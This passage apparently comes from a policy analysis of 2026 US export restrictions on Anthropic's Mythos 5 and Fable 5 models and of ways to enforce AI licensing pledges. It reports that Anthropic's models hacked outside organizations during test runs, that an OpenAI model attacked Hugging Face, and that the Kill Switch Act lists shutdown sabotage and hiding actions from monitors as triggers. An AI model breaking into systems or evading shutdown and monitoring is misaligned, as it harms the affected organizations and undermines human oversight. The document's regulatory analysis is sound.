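The scores alone won't settle a case like that of Amazon's technique. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the technique would score low on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools. But Anthropic also described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other people could easily think of. A regulator would still need a rule for combining the scores and a threshold for acting. It would also need its own scorers, since the companies drafting the scale sell the models it would be used to judge.

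### The letters of June 26 and June 30

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

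So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials were relying on who the customers were rather than on the safeguards, much as the sample license admits vetted security teams first. However, Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the approved organizations were American. Defenders in allied countries had also lost access, and the first step did not restore it.

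On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes his summary of what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models";
- cooperate with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", both for these two models and for later ones;
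- "inform the US government of any malicious activity".

In the June 26 letter, the second pledge covered only the two restricted models. By June 30, the dispute over one jailbreak had led to a pledge that also covered future models.

Before the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic had also strengthened Fable 5's safeguards by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. A designed license would require this kind of safeguard before approval and make the three pledges conditions to meet afterward.

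That figure is much weaker evidence than a 99% pass in the sample license's misuse test, which uses secret requests. Anthropic trained its classifier to stop a jailbreak technique it already knew about, so the result does little to show whether the classifier would stop a new one. The company also did not publish the number of attempts.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This fits poorly with Kessler's testimony to Congress that the department assesses models at that center. If the researchers thought well of the old safeguards, officials must have overruled them or had some other reason for the ban, unless the center reached its view only after June 12.

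On June 30, Anthropic listed four commitments in more detail than Lutnick had given. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it would give government evaluators early access to the model and its safeguards, and provide staff to help them. It would promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It would dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard.

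Anthropic acknowledged that this list mixed new proposals with work it was already doing, and it had been cooperating with the government on testing for nearly two years. It is therefore unclear how much of the list resulted from the restrictions. It is also unclear whether the commitments Lutnick referred to include all four items. If Anthropic cut the computing power it gives to joint research, for example, it would break its published promise but perhaps not its agreement with Commerce.

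### Compared with a designed license

| | Sample license | June 30 arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | A number or named standard for most conditions | None in the reported pledges |
| Deadlines | Set for each condition, such as 72 hours for a serious incident | None in the reported pledges |
| Checking | Tests by the regulator, inspections and logs | No stated procedure; Anthropic separately offered access before release |
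| Public terms | Full conditions | A summary of three pledges; detailed terms undisclosed |
| Consequence of breach | Fines, limits on users, suspension or revocation, depending on the breach | Commerce may restore the export license requirement |
| Notice and appeal | A matter for the licensing statute | None in the letter |

Unlike most voluntary pledges, this arrangement has a stated consequence. As Spencer Fane quotes the letter, Commerce may consider restoring the requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". But the first condition weakens the second, because Commerce could restore the requirement even if Anthropic kept every promise. A developer has more reason to work at keeping its pledges if it knows that doing so will protect it.

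The sanction is also too large for most breaches. Suppose Anthropic took a week to report an attempted misuse that did no harm. The only penalty mentioned in the letter could again cut off hundreds of millions of people, and officials would be reluctant to do that over a late report. They might then do nothing, which would make a second late report more likely. The doubtful legal basis makes this worse because Anthropic could challenge a new restriction in court. It might prefer to settle, as it did in June, because a company can't easily keep its best product offline for as long as a lawsuit takes.

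The letter does not entitle Anthropic to notice or a hearing before the restrictions return. The maker of Makena, an ineffective pregnancy drug, had two and a half years between the FDA's proposal to withdraw approval and the final decision, while Anthropic got 90 minutes. Anthropic said on June 12 that it had received only verbal evidence. The government may well need to act within hours on a dangerous model, but it could still give the developer its evidence the next day, hold a hearing within a week or two, and then publish a decision.

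### GPT-5.6 and the charge of de facto licensing

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but, according to The Straits Times, disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". The Center for American Progress says the administration cleared a broad launch by July 8.

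This was a short staged release with no public criteria for moving to the next stage. Outsiders can't tell whether those 12 days produced any evidence about the model or whether officials simply became more comfortable with it.

The June 2 order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for deciding which models were capable enough to need review. In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for developers of such models and declined to publish it. Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, as they would be under the sample license. But they could still publish the rules that determine which models are covered, how long a review lasts and what result permits a release.

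The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to a de facto licensing system. It says the president now decides, without authority from Congress, what standards a new model must meet, who gets it first and when the public may have it. It imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other's. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* made a similar argument right after the June 12 order.

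Kessler's testimony is some of the best evidence for this charge. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June order. Because Kessler can issue the next letter, a developer that hears this from him will not consider the process entirely voluntary.

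"Licensing" still overstates what happened across the industry. One company received an order and another agreed to a request, but no general rule required developers to get permission before releasing a model. Anthropic's position after June 30 is closer to a conditional license, because it can offer its models only as long as Commerce doesn't restore the requirement.

Supporters of the intervention emphasize what officials knew at the time. A White House official told Axios that they had no choice, and Sacks described the export controls as a last resort after Anthropic refused to act. The warning had also come from a company that had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had little to gain from a false alarm. Mayer Brown had doubts about the law but thought that the models' reported abilities gave the government factual grounds to fear that foreign military intelligence would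 use them. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

Critics raised practical and political objections. R Street argued that all software has flaws that need patching and that finding one is not a national security crisis. Danny Jenkins, who runs the cybersecurity company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that criminals don't care about export rules. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order, and his reaction made it look more like a punishment.

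There is a good case for a brief emergency suspension, because officials had a credible warning about a very capable model and couldn't know within hours how serious it was. The case for the order they issued is much weaker. The order covered every foreigner in the world and kept Fable 5 offline for more than two weeks. The government could have found out in a few days whether other public models did the same things.

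Anthropic said on June 12 that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Much of its disagreement with the administration was therefore about how officials used this power and whether this model was unsafe.

### Anthropic's treatment after June

After OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic checked its own cybersecurity tests. PBS reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found that its models had hacked three outside organizations. This finding, made within a month of the June 30 letter, could have tested the pledges. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

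Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber tests that day, after finding signs that Claude may have reached the internet. It identified the three intrusions on July 24, notified the affected organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The models had been running without the classifiers and monitoring that protect the public versions, so the safeguard at the center of the June dispute was not in use.

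Whether Anthropic kept its pledges depends on how one reads them. It searched for security risks on its own initiative and acted on what it found, but only after a competitor's disclosure. Having promised to detect such risks "proactively", it might have checked earlier that its test environments were sealed. The duty to report "malicious activity" is even less clear. It could cover only people who misuse the models, or it could also cover a model that breaks into a real company during a badly configured test.

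The sample license would settle most of this, because it requires notice of any such break-in within 72 hours of the first credible internal report. Anthropic would have had until July 26 to tell the regulator if that report was the one on July 23, or until July 27 if it was the confirmation on July 24. Anthropic and the regulator could still disagree about which report counted, but the deadline would differ by only one day.

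On September 1, Lutnick said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked," in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), and added that the administration now trusted the company. He didn't say which actions had satisfied him. Axios' account doesn't mention the July intrusions, so it is unclear whether he had considered them.

Anthropic's performance and its diplomacy may both have mattered. Lutnick had addressed the June 30 letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, rather than to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, with whom the administration had clashed. Axios credits Brown with repairing the relationship through repeated conversations with officials. At a meeting of G20 ministers the day after Lutnick's interview, Brown praised one of Trump's posts about data centers. Because the pledges contain no measures of compliance, nobody outside the talks can separate the effect of keeping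 them from the effect of the improved relationship.

The Pentagon, by contrast, had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes in March, after the company insisted on limits to how the government could use its models. In August a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations as unconstitutional retaliation. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one at the end of September, around the time Anthropic signed the White House accord. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory alter it through updates. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling.

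In the autumn of 2026, the Commerce Secretary trusted Anthropic while the Pentagon still classed it as a risk. The two were judging different things, but a developer would struggle to tell what conduct the government rewards. Anthropic's ability to update a model counted against it in court, although the company had used that ability in June to add the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique.

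In November, Commerce set export conditions more openly by publishing a rule on foreign companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. The rule includes a numerical limit on computing power, a list of restricted countries and a 90-day transition period, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It does not cover access to models. A chip supplier can look up how much computing power requires a license, whereas the June letters gave Anthropic no comparable threshold for its models.

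## How later sanctions can depend on kept and broken pledges

Commerce's June 30 letter gave Anthropic a strong but crude reason to keep its pledges, because it might lose both models again if it broke one. A licensing law could use a smaller threat that is easier to carry out. The regulator would give each developer a good or bad *standing* based on its record. A developer in bad standing would face more tests, a smaller market and a longer wait for its next approval, so most of the penalty for a broken pledge would fall on models it had not yet released.

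### When it pays to keep a pledge

Suppose a developer has promised to stop adding users if its model passes a capability threshold, and the model passes it. Keeping the promise costs the developer c, the profit from the users it turns away. If it breaks the promise, the regulator finds out with probability p, the detection rate. The developer then pays a fine F and falls into bad standing, which costs it L in profit the following year. Because money next year is worth less than money now, the developer multiplies L by a discount factor d, between 0 and 1.

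The total penalty is F + dL, but the developer pays it only if the regulator detects the breach. A developer that cares only about money will therefore keep the promise if

c ≤ p(F + dL).

In an invented example, keeping the promise costs the developer $200 million, the fine for breaking it is $1 million, and d is 0.9. Bad standing delays the next model by three months, and each month of delay costs $1 billion in profit, so L is $3 billion. If the regulator detects one breach in five, breaking the promise costs about $540 million on average, which is more than $200 million, so the developer keeps it. If the regulator detects only one in twenty, the average cost falls to $135 million and the developer breaks the promise. The developer keeps the promise when the detection rate is above about 7.4%.

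The fine accounts for only $200,000 of the $540 million and $50,000 of the $135 million. To deter the breach by itself, it would have to be $1 billion at the higher detection rate and $4 billion at the lower one. The loss of standing also grows with the developer's business, whereas a fine fixed by statute matters less as revenue rises.

But the threat of future losses deters a developer only if it gives those losses enough weight. A company may give them little weight if it thinks Congress will soon repeal the licensing law, or that one more release will put it permanently ahead of its rivals. If its discount factor drops to 0.3, the expected cost of a breach is about $180 million even at the higher detection rate, and the company breaks its pledge. This kind of sanction is therefore least reliable in a close race, when the public may need the pledge most.

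Executives may also care less about the future than their company does. *Profitable Misconduct* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) shows that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement against both the company and the managers themselves. An executive whose bonus depends on this year's sales may have left before the next model is due. A license could require the company to hold back part of its executives' pay for several years and cancel that pay if a breach comes to light.

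Admati and colleagues also warn that reducing penalties for companies that report themselves can make misconduct more profitable. In the invented example, the full penalty is about $2.7 billion. At a detection rate of one in five, a developer that has already broken its promise saves money by confessing only if the discount is more than 80%. But a discount of more than about 93% cuts the penalty below $200 million, so the developer can profit by breaking its promise and then confessing. The regulator therefore has to choose a discount between 80% and about 93%. At a detection rate of one in twenty, no discount works, because any discount large enough to make a guilty developer confess also makes the breach profitable.

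The formula also assumes that the regulator never penalizes an innocent developer. False alarms would weaken the incentive, since a developer could lose its standing even if it kept its pledge.

### Harrington's model

The theory of record-based enforcement grew out of a puzzle about pollution rules. According to *Regulatory dealing*, the US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw and sought penalties that were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied much of the time. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in which the regulator's treatment of a firm depends on the firm's past behavior.

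In his model, the agency divides firms into two groups:

1. It inspects firms in the good group rarely and punishes their violations lightly or not at all.
2. If it catches a firm in the good group breaking the rules, it moves the firm to the bad group.
3. It inspects firms in the bad group more often and fines violators heavily.
4. If an inspection shows that a firm in the bad group is complying, the firm can return to the good group.

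Suppose 100 factories would each have to spend $50,000 a year to comply with a pollution law. The law caps the fine at $100,000, and the agency can inspect eight factories a year. Under uniform enforcement, a violator faces an 8% chance of inspection and an expected fine of $8,000. Since that is less than the cost of complying, every factory pollutes.

Now suppose the agency uses two groups. It inspects 5% of the good group each year and fines nobody there, but moves violators to the bad group. It inspects 20% of the bad group each year and fines violators $100,000. Complying saves a factory in the bad group an expected $20,000 a year in fines, which is less than the $50,000 cost. But it also gives the factory a one-in-five chance each year of returning to the good group, where it can expect to pollute for about 20 years before the next inspection. If a dollar next year is worth 95 cents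 now, that chance is worth about $33,000 a year. The total benefit is about $53,000, so the factory complies.

In the long run, about 20 factories are in the bad group and comply, while the other 80 are in the good group and pollute. The agency still carries out eight inspections a year, four in each group. Compliance has risen from zero to 20%, although the maximum fine hasn't changed and the agency never collects any fines.

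Most of this gain comes simply from concentrating the inspections. If the agency had used all eight on a fixed list of 16 factories, each would have faced an expected fine of $50,000, just enough to make it comply. The prospect of leaving the bad group accounts for the other four factories. (Different inspection rates would give a bigger advantage.)

It might be tolerable for 80 factories in good standing to break the rules if the pollution is minor, but a regulator can't let four developers in five leave their model weights unprotected until an inspector comes. Firms behave this way in the model because being in the bad group has little consequence beyond having to comply there. A licensing authority can make bad standing a penalty in itself by delaying a developer's next model, which gives the developer a reason to comply while its standing is still good.

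Harrington's model is more useful for a developer that has already lost its good standing. If that loss were permanent, the developer would have only the fine left to lose, and a $1 million fine won't deter a breach worth $200 million. The regulator therefore has to offer the developer a way to regain good standing.

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, changed Harrington's model so that firms enter the bad group at random and leave only after they pass an inspection. The agency then no longer has to inspect the good group. In the example above, this would cut the number of inspections from eight to four without changing any factory's incentives. An AI regulator could choose developers for intensive audits this way, but it shouldn't describe them as in bad standing, since they would have done nothing wrong.

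Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *Experimental study of Compliance and leverage*, ran a laboratory experiment in which participants moved between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Participants' compliance responded less sharply to these incentives than the model predicted, which the researchers attributed to people's limited ability to calculate the best strategy. Companies with lawyers and accountants may calculate better, but a regulator should still aim well above the 7.4% detection rate in the earlier example instead of assuming that every developer will start complying at exactly that rate.

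*Regulatory dealing* explains the original puzzle differently, suggesting that the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. An AI regulator might be tempted to do the same, for instance by overlooking late incident reports from a company that protects its weights well. This could be sensible, but if the regulator didn't record such favors, the company's record would be useless to the next official who relied on it.

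The limited number of inspectors is also a problem, which *Enforcement Leverage with Fixed Inspection Capacity* addresses. If many firms fall into the bad group at once, the agency can't inspect each of them as often as it threatened. This should be less serious for frontier AI, because there are so few large developers that a regulator could visit all of them regularly, though its inspectors might still miss the evidence.

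### A ladder of sanctions

Two levels of standing are too few for breaches that range from a late report to stolen weights. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a series of sanctions that become more severe if a company keeps breaking the rules. They drew it as a pyramid with the mildest sanctions at the base, because the regulator should use those most often.

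They argued that persuasion is cheap and works on companies that intend to comply, while punishing such companies for honest mistakes breeds resentment and lawsuits. But other companies will exploit a regulator that only persuades. The regulator therefore starts with persuasion, escalates if the company doesn't respond and relents once it does. The threat of severe penalties makes companies take the earlier warnings seriously.

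Their argument drew on game theory. Scholz found in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* that cooperation between firms and regulators depends on an enforcement strategy that is both "vengeful and forgiving". Firms also have to care enough about future encounters to give up a quick gain from evasion, so d can't be too low in the compliance condition.

Applied to the sample license, the ladder might look like this. The sanctions would come on top of the fines the license already imposes.

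| Sanction | Example of a breach | How the developer recovers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | An incident report arrives ten hours late and nobody was harmed | The warning lapses after a year without another breach |
| More checks | A second late report within a year leads to monthly misuse tests | Three months of passed tests and punctual reports |
| Narrower access | The live model blocks 97% of test requests instead of 99%, so only vetted teams may use it | It passes a new test within 14 days |
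| Delay of the next model | The developer keeps adding users after the model passes the capability threshold | It serves the delay; an independent check of its controls can shorten it |
| Suspension | The model fails its retest, or a site holding the weights lacks a required control | The regulator confirms the repair |
| Revocation | Managers deliberately conceal a serious incident | A new application, with an outside monitor in place |

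The regulator shouldn't always start with the mildest sanction. If the first breach of every pledge brought only a warning, a calculating company would expect to get away with breaking each pledge once. Moving up one sanction at a time would also take too long. At three months a step, the regulator would need well over a year to reach revocation, and by then customers might have moved to another model. The regulator should instead choose the starting sanction according to the seriousness of the breach, then use the company's record to decide how far to move up from there.

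Delaying the next model is probably the most useful of these sanctions, because it costs the developer a lot of money while hospitals and other existing customers keep the system they depend on. Better detection lets the regulator use milder sanctions. In the earlier example, where each month of delay costs the developer $1 billion, a delay of about 33 days would be enough to deter a breach worth $200 million if the regulator detects one in five breaches. If it detects only one in twenty, the delay would have to be longer than four months.

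The delay should not apply to safety repairs, and the regulator may need to shorten it if the next model has much better safeguards than the current one. The regulator could then limit the new model to existing customers so that the developer is still penalized.

### Forfeitable bonds

A regulator could also require the developer to deposit money before release. The developer would get the money back with interest if it kept its pledges until the license ended, but would forfeit some or all of it if it broke one. A deposit of size B changes the compliance condition to c ≤ p(F + B + dL).

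With a detection rate of one in five, a $500 million bond adds $100 million to the expected cost of a breach. The bond helps most when the prospect of future losses is a weak deterrent. In the example where the developer's discount factor had dropped to 0.3, the bond would raise the expected cost from $180 million to $280 million, and the developer would keep its promise again. The money also remains available if the company goes bankrupt, and forfeiting it doesn't cut off any users.

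The main difficulty is the size of the bond. If a developer expected no future profits and stood to gain $200 million from a breach, the bond would have to be about $1 billion to deter it with a one-in-five chance of detection, or $4 billion with a one-in-twenty chance. Few newcomers could afford either. An insurer could provide the bond for a fee and would then have its own reason to examine the developer's safeguards. But the bond would deter the developer only if the insurer could recover the money from the developer or raise its fees after a breach.

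US coal mining law offers a precedent. Since 1977, it has required companies to post a bond before they open a surface mine, so that there is money to restore the land. Some states accepted a large company's own guarantee instead, but those guarantees looked much less secure when several big coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A frontier developer's bond should therefore be cash or a guarantee from another institution. The regulator also shouldn't keep forfeited money for its own budget, because it would then profit from finding breaches.

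### Who could suspend a model

Three federal proposals would give the government power to stop a frontier model. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a House bill, comes from Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican). The third proposal is Anthropic's draft bill.

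| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting Commerce and the head of national intelligence |
| Required finding | A present or impending risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from specified causes | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape | A serious incident has already occurred |
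| Duration | Up to 45 days at first, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | Not reported | No limit stated |
| Challenge | A hearing first; court review once the order is final | The government must persuade the judge before the model stops | A request to reconsider within 48 hours, or an appeal to court within 60 days |
| Maximum civil penalty for defying an order | $10 million a day | Not reported | $20 million a day |

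The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed procedure. The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making a full finding. Unless the danger is too urgent, the Secretary must first give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. Every order must state the terms for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets those terms or the imminent risk has passed.

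The Secretary may also issue an order narrower than a complete shutdown, restricting certain users or uses or allowing the model to run only with specified safeguards. Such an order could resemble Anthropic's June settlement, but with written conditions in place of a summary of pledges. The bill also covers internal use, and an order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs.

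CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft would bar every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft's main weakness is probably speed, because a judge can act quickly in an emergency but officials may need hours to assemble technical evidence that the judge can follow. The same process protects the developer from an official who acts on a hunch.

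Under the AI Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security could act only after a qualifying incident, such as a model sabotaging an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitors, pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Some of these can happen before anyone is hurt, so the department could sometimes act before then. But the incident must occur outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill might therefore not have covered that attack, the best-known loss of control in 2026.

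The June restrictions on Anthropic would have been harder to impose under any of these proposals. No qualifying incident had been reported, so the Kill Switch Act would not have applied. Anthropic's draft would have required officials to convince a judge that catastrophe was imminent, and the FRONTIER Act would have required Lutnick to reach a similar conclusion himself. Anthropic argued in its defense that other models found the same software flaws, but this might not have helped it much, because the bill's exemption for publicly accessible information requires a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

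The FRONTIER Act would not entirely rule out another order like the one in June. It would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence. A future administration could give that reason again and argue that the procedure does not apply.

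None of the suspension powers depends on whether a developer broke a pledge. A company that had broken many pledges could avoid suspension if officials found no emergency, and one that had kept them all could still lose its model. That is appropriate for emergencies, but a conditional license also needs a power to impose smaller sanctions based on past conduct. The Kill Switch Act comes closest to providing one because it requires officials to consider previous violations when they set a fine. They must also consider good-faith efforts and voluntary disclosure, which raises the problem of excessive discounts that Admati and colleagues identified.

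The FRONTIER Act deals with broken pledges separately. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says large developers would have to follow their own safety frameworks or pay up to $1 million per violation per day. A breach lasting a year could cost $365 million. At a detection rate of one in five, the expected fine would be $73 million, far more than under California's law but still too little by itself to deter the $200 million breach.

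### The bills in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring.

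The July bill would override state rules on safety disclosures, outside audits and incident reports. The revised outline that Trahan published on November 19 would instead set a national minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. As of November 26, she had not released the text of a new bill.

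The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, and his election in November as chair of the House Democratic caucus may help him get it onto the next session's agenda. Anthropic's proposal was still an early private draft when Baker Botts described it in November.

Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But AP reports that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. To override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A bill with Republican sponsors therefore has a better chance of becoming law, which gives Trahan a reason to keep Obernolte's support.

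### Would a regulator revoke a popular model?

A developer may doubt that any official will shut down a model that millions of people use, in which case the threat deters it much less. Suppose the developer loses the $3 billion only if the regulator detects a breach and then carries out its threat. With the earlier figures and a detection rate of one in five, the developer will keep its promise only if it thinks there is at least a 37% chance that the regulator will follow through after detecting a breach.

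There are good reasons for doubt. The FDA took years to withdraw Makena, a drug that didn't work, and people would notice the loss of a useful AI model much sooner. The June order shows that officials can shut down a popular model, but they lifted the restrictions after eighteen days, and the disruption may make them more reluctant next time. Lieu argues in *AI already too powerful* that in June the government had "nothing between 'do nothing' and a shutdown felt around the world".

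The best response is to use sanctions that don't disrupt service for existing users. Stopping new sign-ups, delaying the next model and taking a bond all penalize the developer without cutting off users such as hospitals. These sanctions are also more credible, because officials face fewer complaints for delaying an unreleased model than for shutting down a service people already use.

Preparation can make a necessary suspension less disruptive. The Kill Switch Act would have officials consider requiring developers to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities or move customers to an earlier version. A license could require developers to practice these steps each year. It could also make some sanctions automatic, such as restricting the model to vetted teams after it fails a test. These sanctions would depend less on officials' courage, because officials would have to justify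 sparing a developer.

These measures work less well if the government depends on the developer, or if officials believe that slowing it down would help China. Even a threatened delay might then not be credible. The regulator could still use a bond, but would have to collect it before the developer becomes indispensable. Overall, the objection is strong against revoking a license and much weaker against lesser sanctions.

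### Developers without a record

A new company has no good standing to lose. Treating it as trustworthy would let it make a quick profit before anyone found out how it behaves, while treating it like a proven offender would be unfair and would protect established companies.

Staged release, combined with frequent checks, lets a newcomer earn good standing. This may work because, in Harrington's model, the prospect of better treatment is itself a reason to comply. A bond can partly make up for the newcomer's missing record. Its size should depend on how much harm a breach could cause and how many users the company has, so that a small company with 50 vetted customers doesn't have to deposit as much as one serving the public.

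The regulator should also not read too much into an established company's clean record. If the regulator detects one breach in five, a company that breaks one pledge every year still has about a 51% chance of a clean record after three years. If it detects one in twenty, the chance is 86%. The regulator should therefore keep doing some random checks on established companies, which would also reduce their advantage over newcomers.

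Companies may try to escape a bad record by starting again under another name. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind a developer's affiliates and successors, and a standing system could use the same rule. It would be harder to deal with a team of researchers who leave a disgraced company and found a new one. Holding the breach against every former employee would punish people who had no part in it, so the regulator should consider only the executives responsible.

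### Political punishment

Officials can abuse a system that lets them reward and punish companies. An administration could find its critics in breach for conduct that it overlooks in its friends. A federal judge has already found that one of the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation.

A fixed schedule that left officials no discretion might give the same sanction to an honest mistake and a deliberate deception, and developers would learn exactly how much misconduct they could commit without facing a harsher sanction. A better rule would tie each type of breach to a narrow range of sanctions on the ladder and require officials to explain in writing why they chose one within that range. They would have to publish the decision unless secrecy was necessary, and the developer could appeal.

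The FRONTIER Act has several of these protections, including written reasons, time limits and notice to Congress within three days. But it gives the final decision to one person, the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary must consult the new under secretary for AI security, but the Secretary would appoint that official, who can't block an order. A developer generally can't go to court over a provisional order until the Secretary makes it final, which could take 45 days. In that time, a company losing $1 billion a month in profit would lose about $1.5 billion before a judge looked at the evidence.

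The bill does let courts hear claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. That exception might not cover a company's claim that the Secretary used a valid power to punish its political speech. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order within a few days while the order stays in force. The order would still protect the public during a real emergency, and an official with a grudge would have to defend it much sooner.

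Ordinary breaches are not so urgent. Congress could let a bipartisan commission with staggered terms decide a developer's standing, and leave only emergency orders to the Secretary. A commission would be slower, and it would not fully insulate developers from politics, because presidents have recently claimed more power to remove commissioners. But it would stop a displeased official from single-handedly lowering a company's standing or delaying its next model.

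## Public records and reputation as enforcement

A commission that decides a developer's standing needs a compliance record showing which pledges the developer made and whether it kept them. If the commission publishes the record, others can act on it too. A hospital can buy its model elsewhere, an insurer can charge more, and an engineer can turn down a job. These reputational sanctions cost the government very little, and they don't require an official to shut anything down. But they are much stronger when a broken pledge hurts the developer's own customers than when it hurts people who aren't its customers.

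### What the record should contain

Suppose a developer with the sample license breaks the fifth condition, which requires the developer to stop adding users once its model passes a capability threshold. An invented entry in the public record might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Original pledge | January 10: no new users from 24 hours after the model completes the simulated break-in in at least 3 of 10 attempts |
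| Later changes | February 20: the developer asked to raise the threshold to 5 of 10; the regulator refused |
| Evidence | March 3: the model succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts; account logs show new users until March 9 |
| Finding | April 2: the developer broke the pledge for five days |
| Developer's reply | The testing team did not tell the sales team about the result |
| Remedy | The developer removed the new users and linked its test results to the sign-up system; the regulator confirmed this on May 6 |

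Without the original wording, a reader can't tell whether the developer kept a pledge or renegotiated it, as drug companies in Europe often do. The wording must also be public. Nobody outside the talks could write a full entry for Anthropic's June 2026 pledges, because Commerce published only a summary.

The finding needs more options than "kept" and "broken". A pledge may not be due yet, the developer may have changed it before it was due, or nobody may have checked. The record should never list an unchecked pledge as kept. It should also list the pledges a developer kept, since otherwise a company that made 50 promises and broke two would look worse than one that made a single promise and broke it.

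### Who can act on it

Large customers are better placed to use the record than individual subscribers, who will rarely read it. A bank could insist on a contract that lets it leave without penalty if the regulator finds that the developer failed to protect its weights. Business partners can also refuse to sell a model through their own services until the developer fixes a problem.

Investors can sell their shares or demand better terms at the next funding round. They will do so mostly when they expect the breach to reduce profits, so their reaction depends on what they think customers, courts and regulators will do.

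An insurer has a more direct interest in harm to outsiders. If the law makes a developer pay for damage its model does to outsiders, and the insurer covers that liability, the insurer has a reason to read the public record before any damage occurs. It can charge a higher premium to a developer that reports incidents late, or refuse to insure that developer. This works less well for catastrophes, because an insurer normally caps what it will pay, so it has little reason to care about losses above the cap.

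Staff may have the most bargaining power, since few people can build a frontier model and rival companies want to hire them. They also know things that aren't in the public record. But employees who own shares lose money if the company's reputation suffers, which may discourage them from speaking up.

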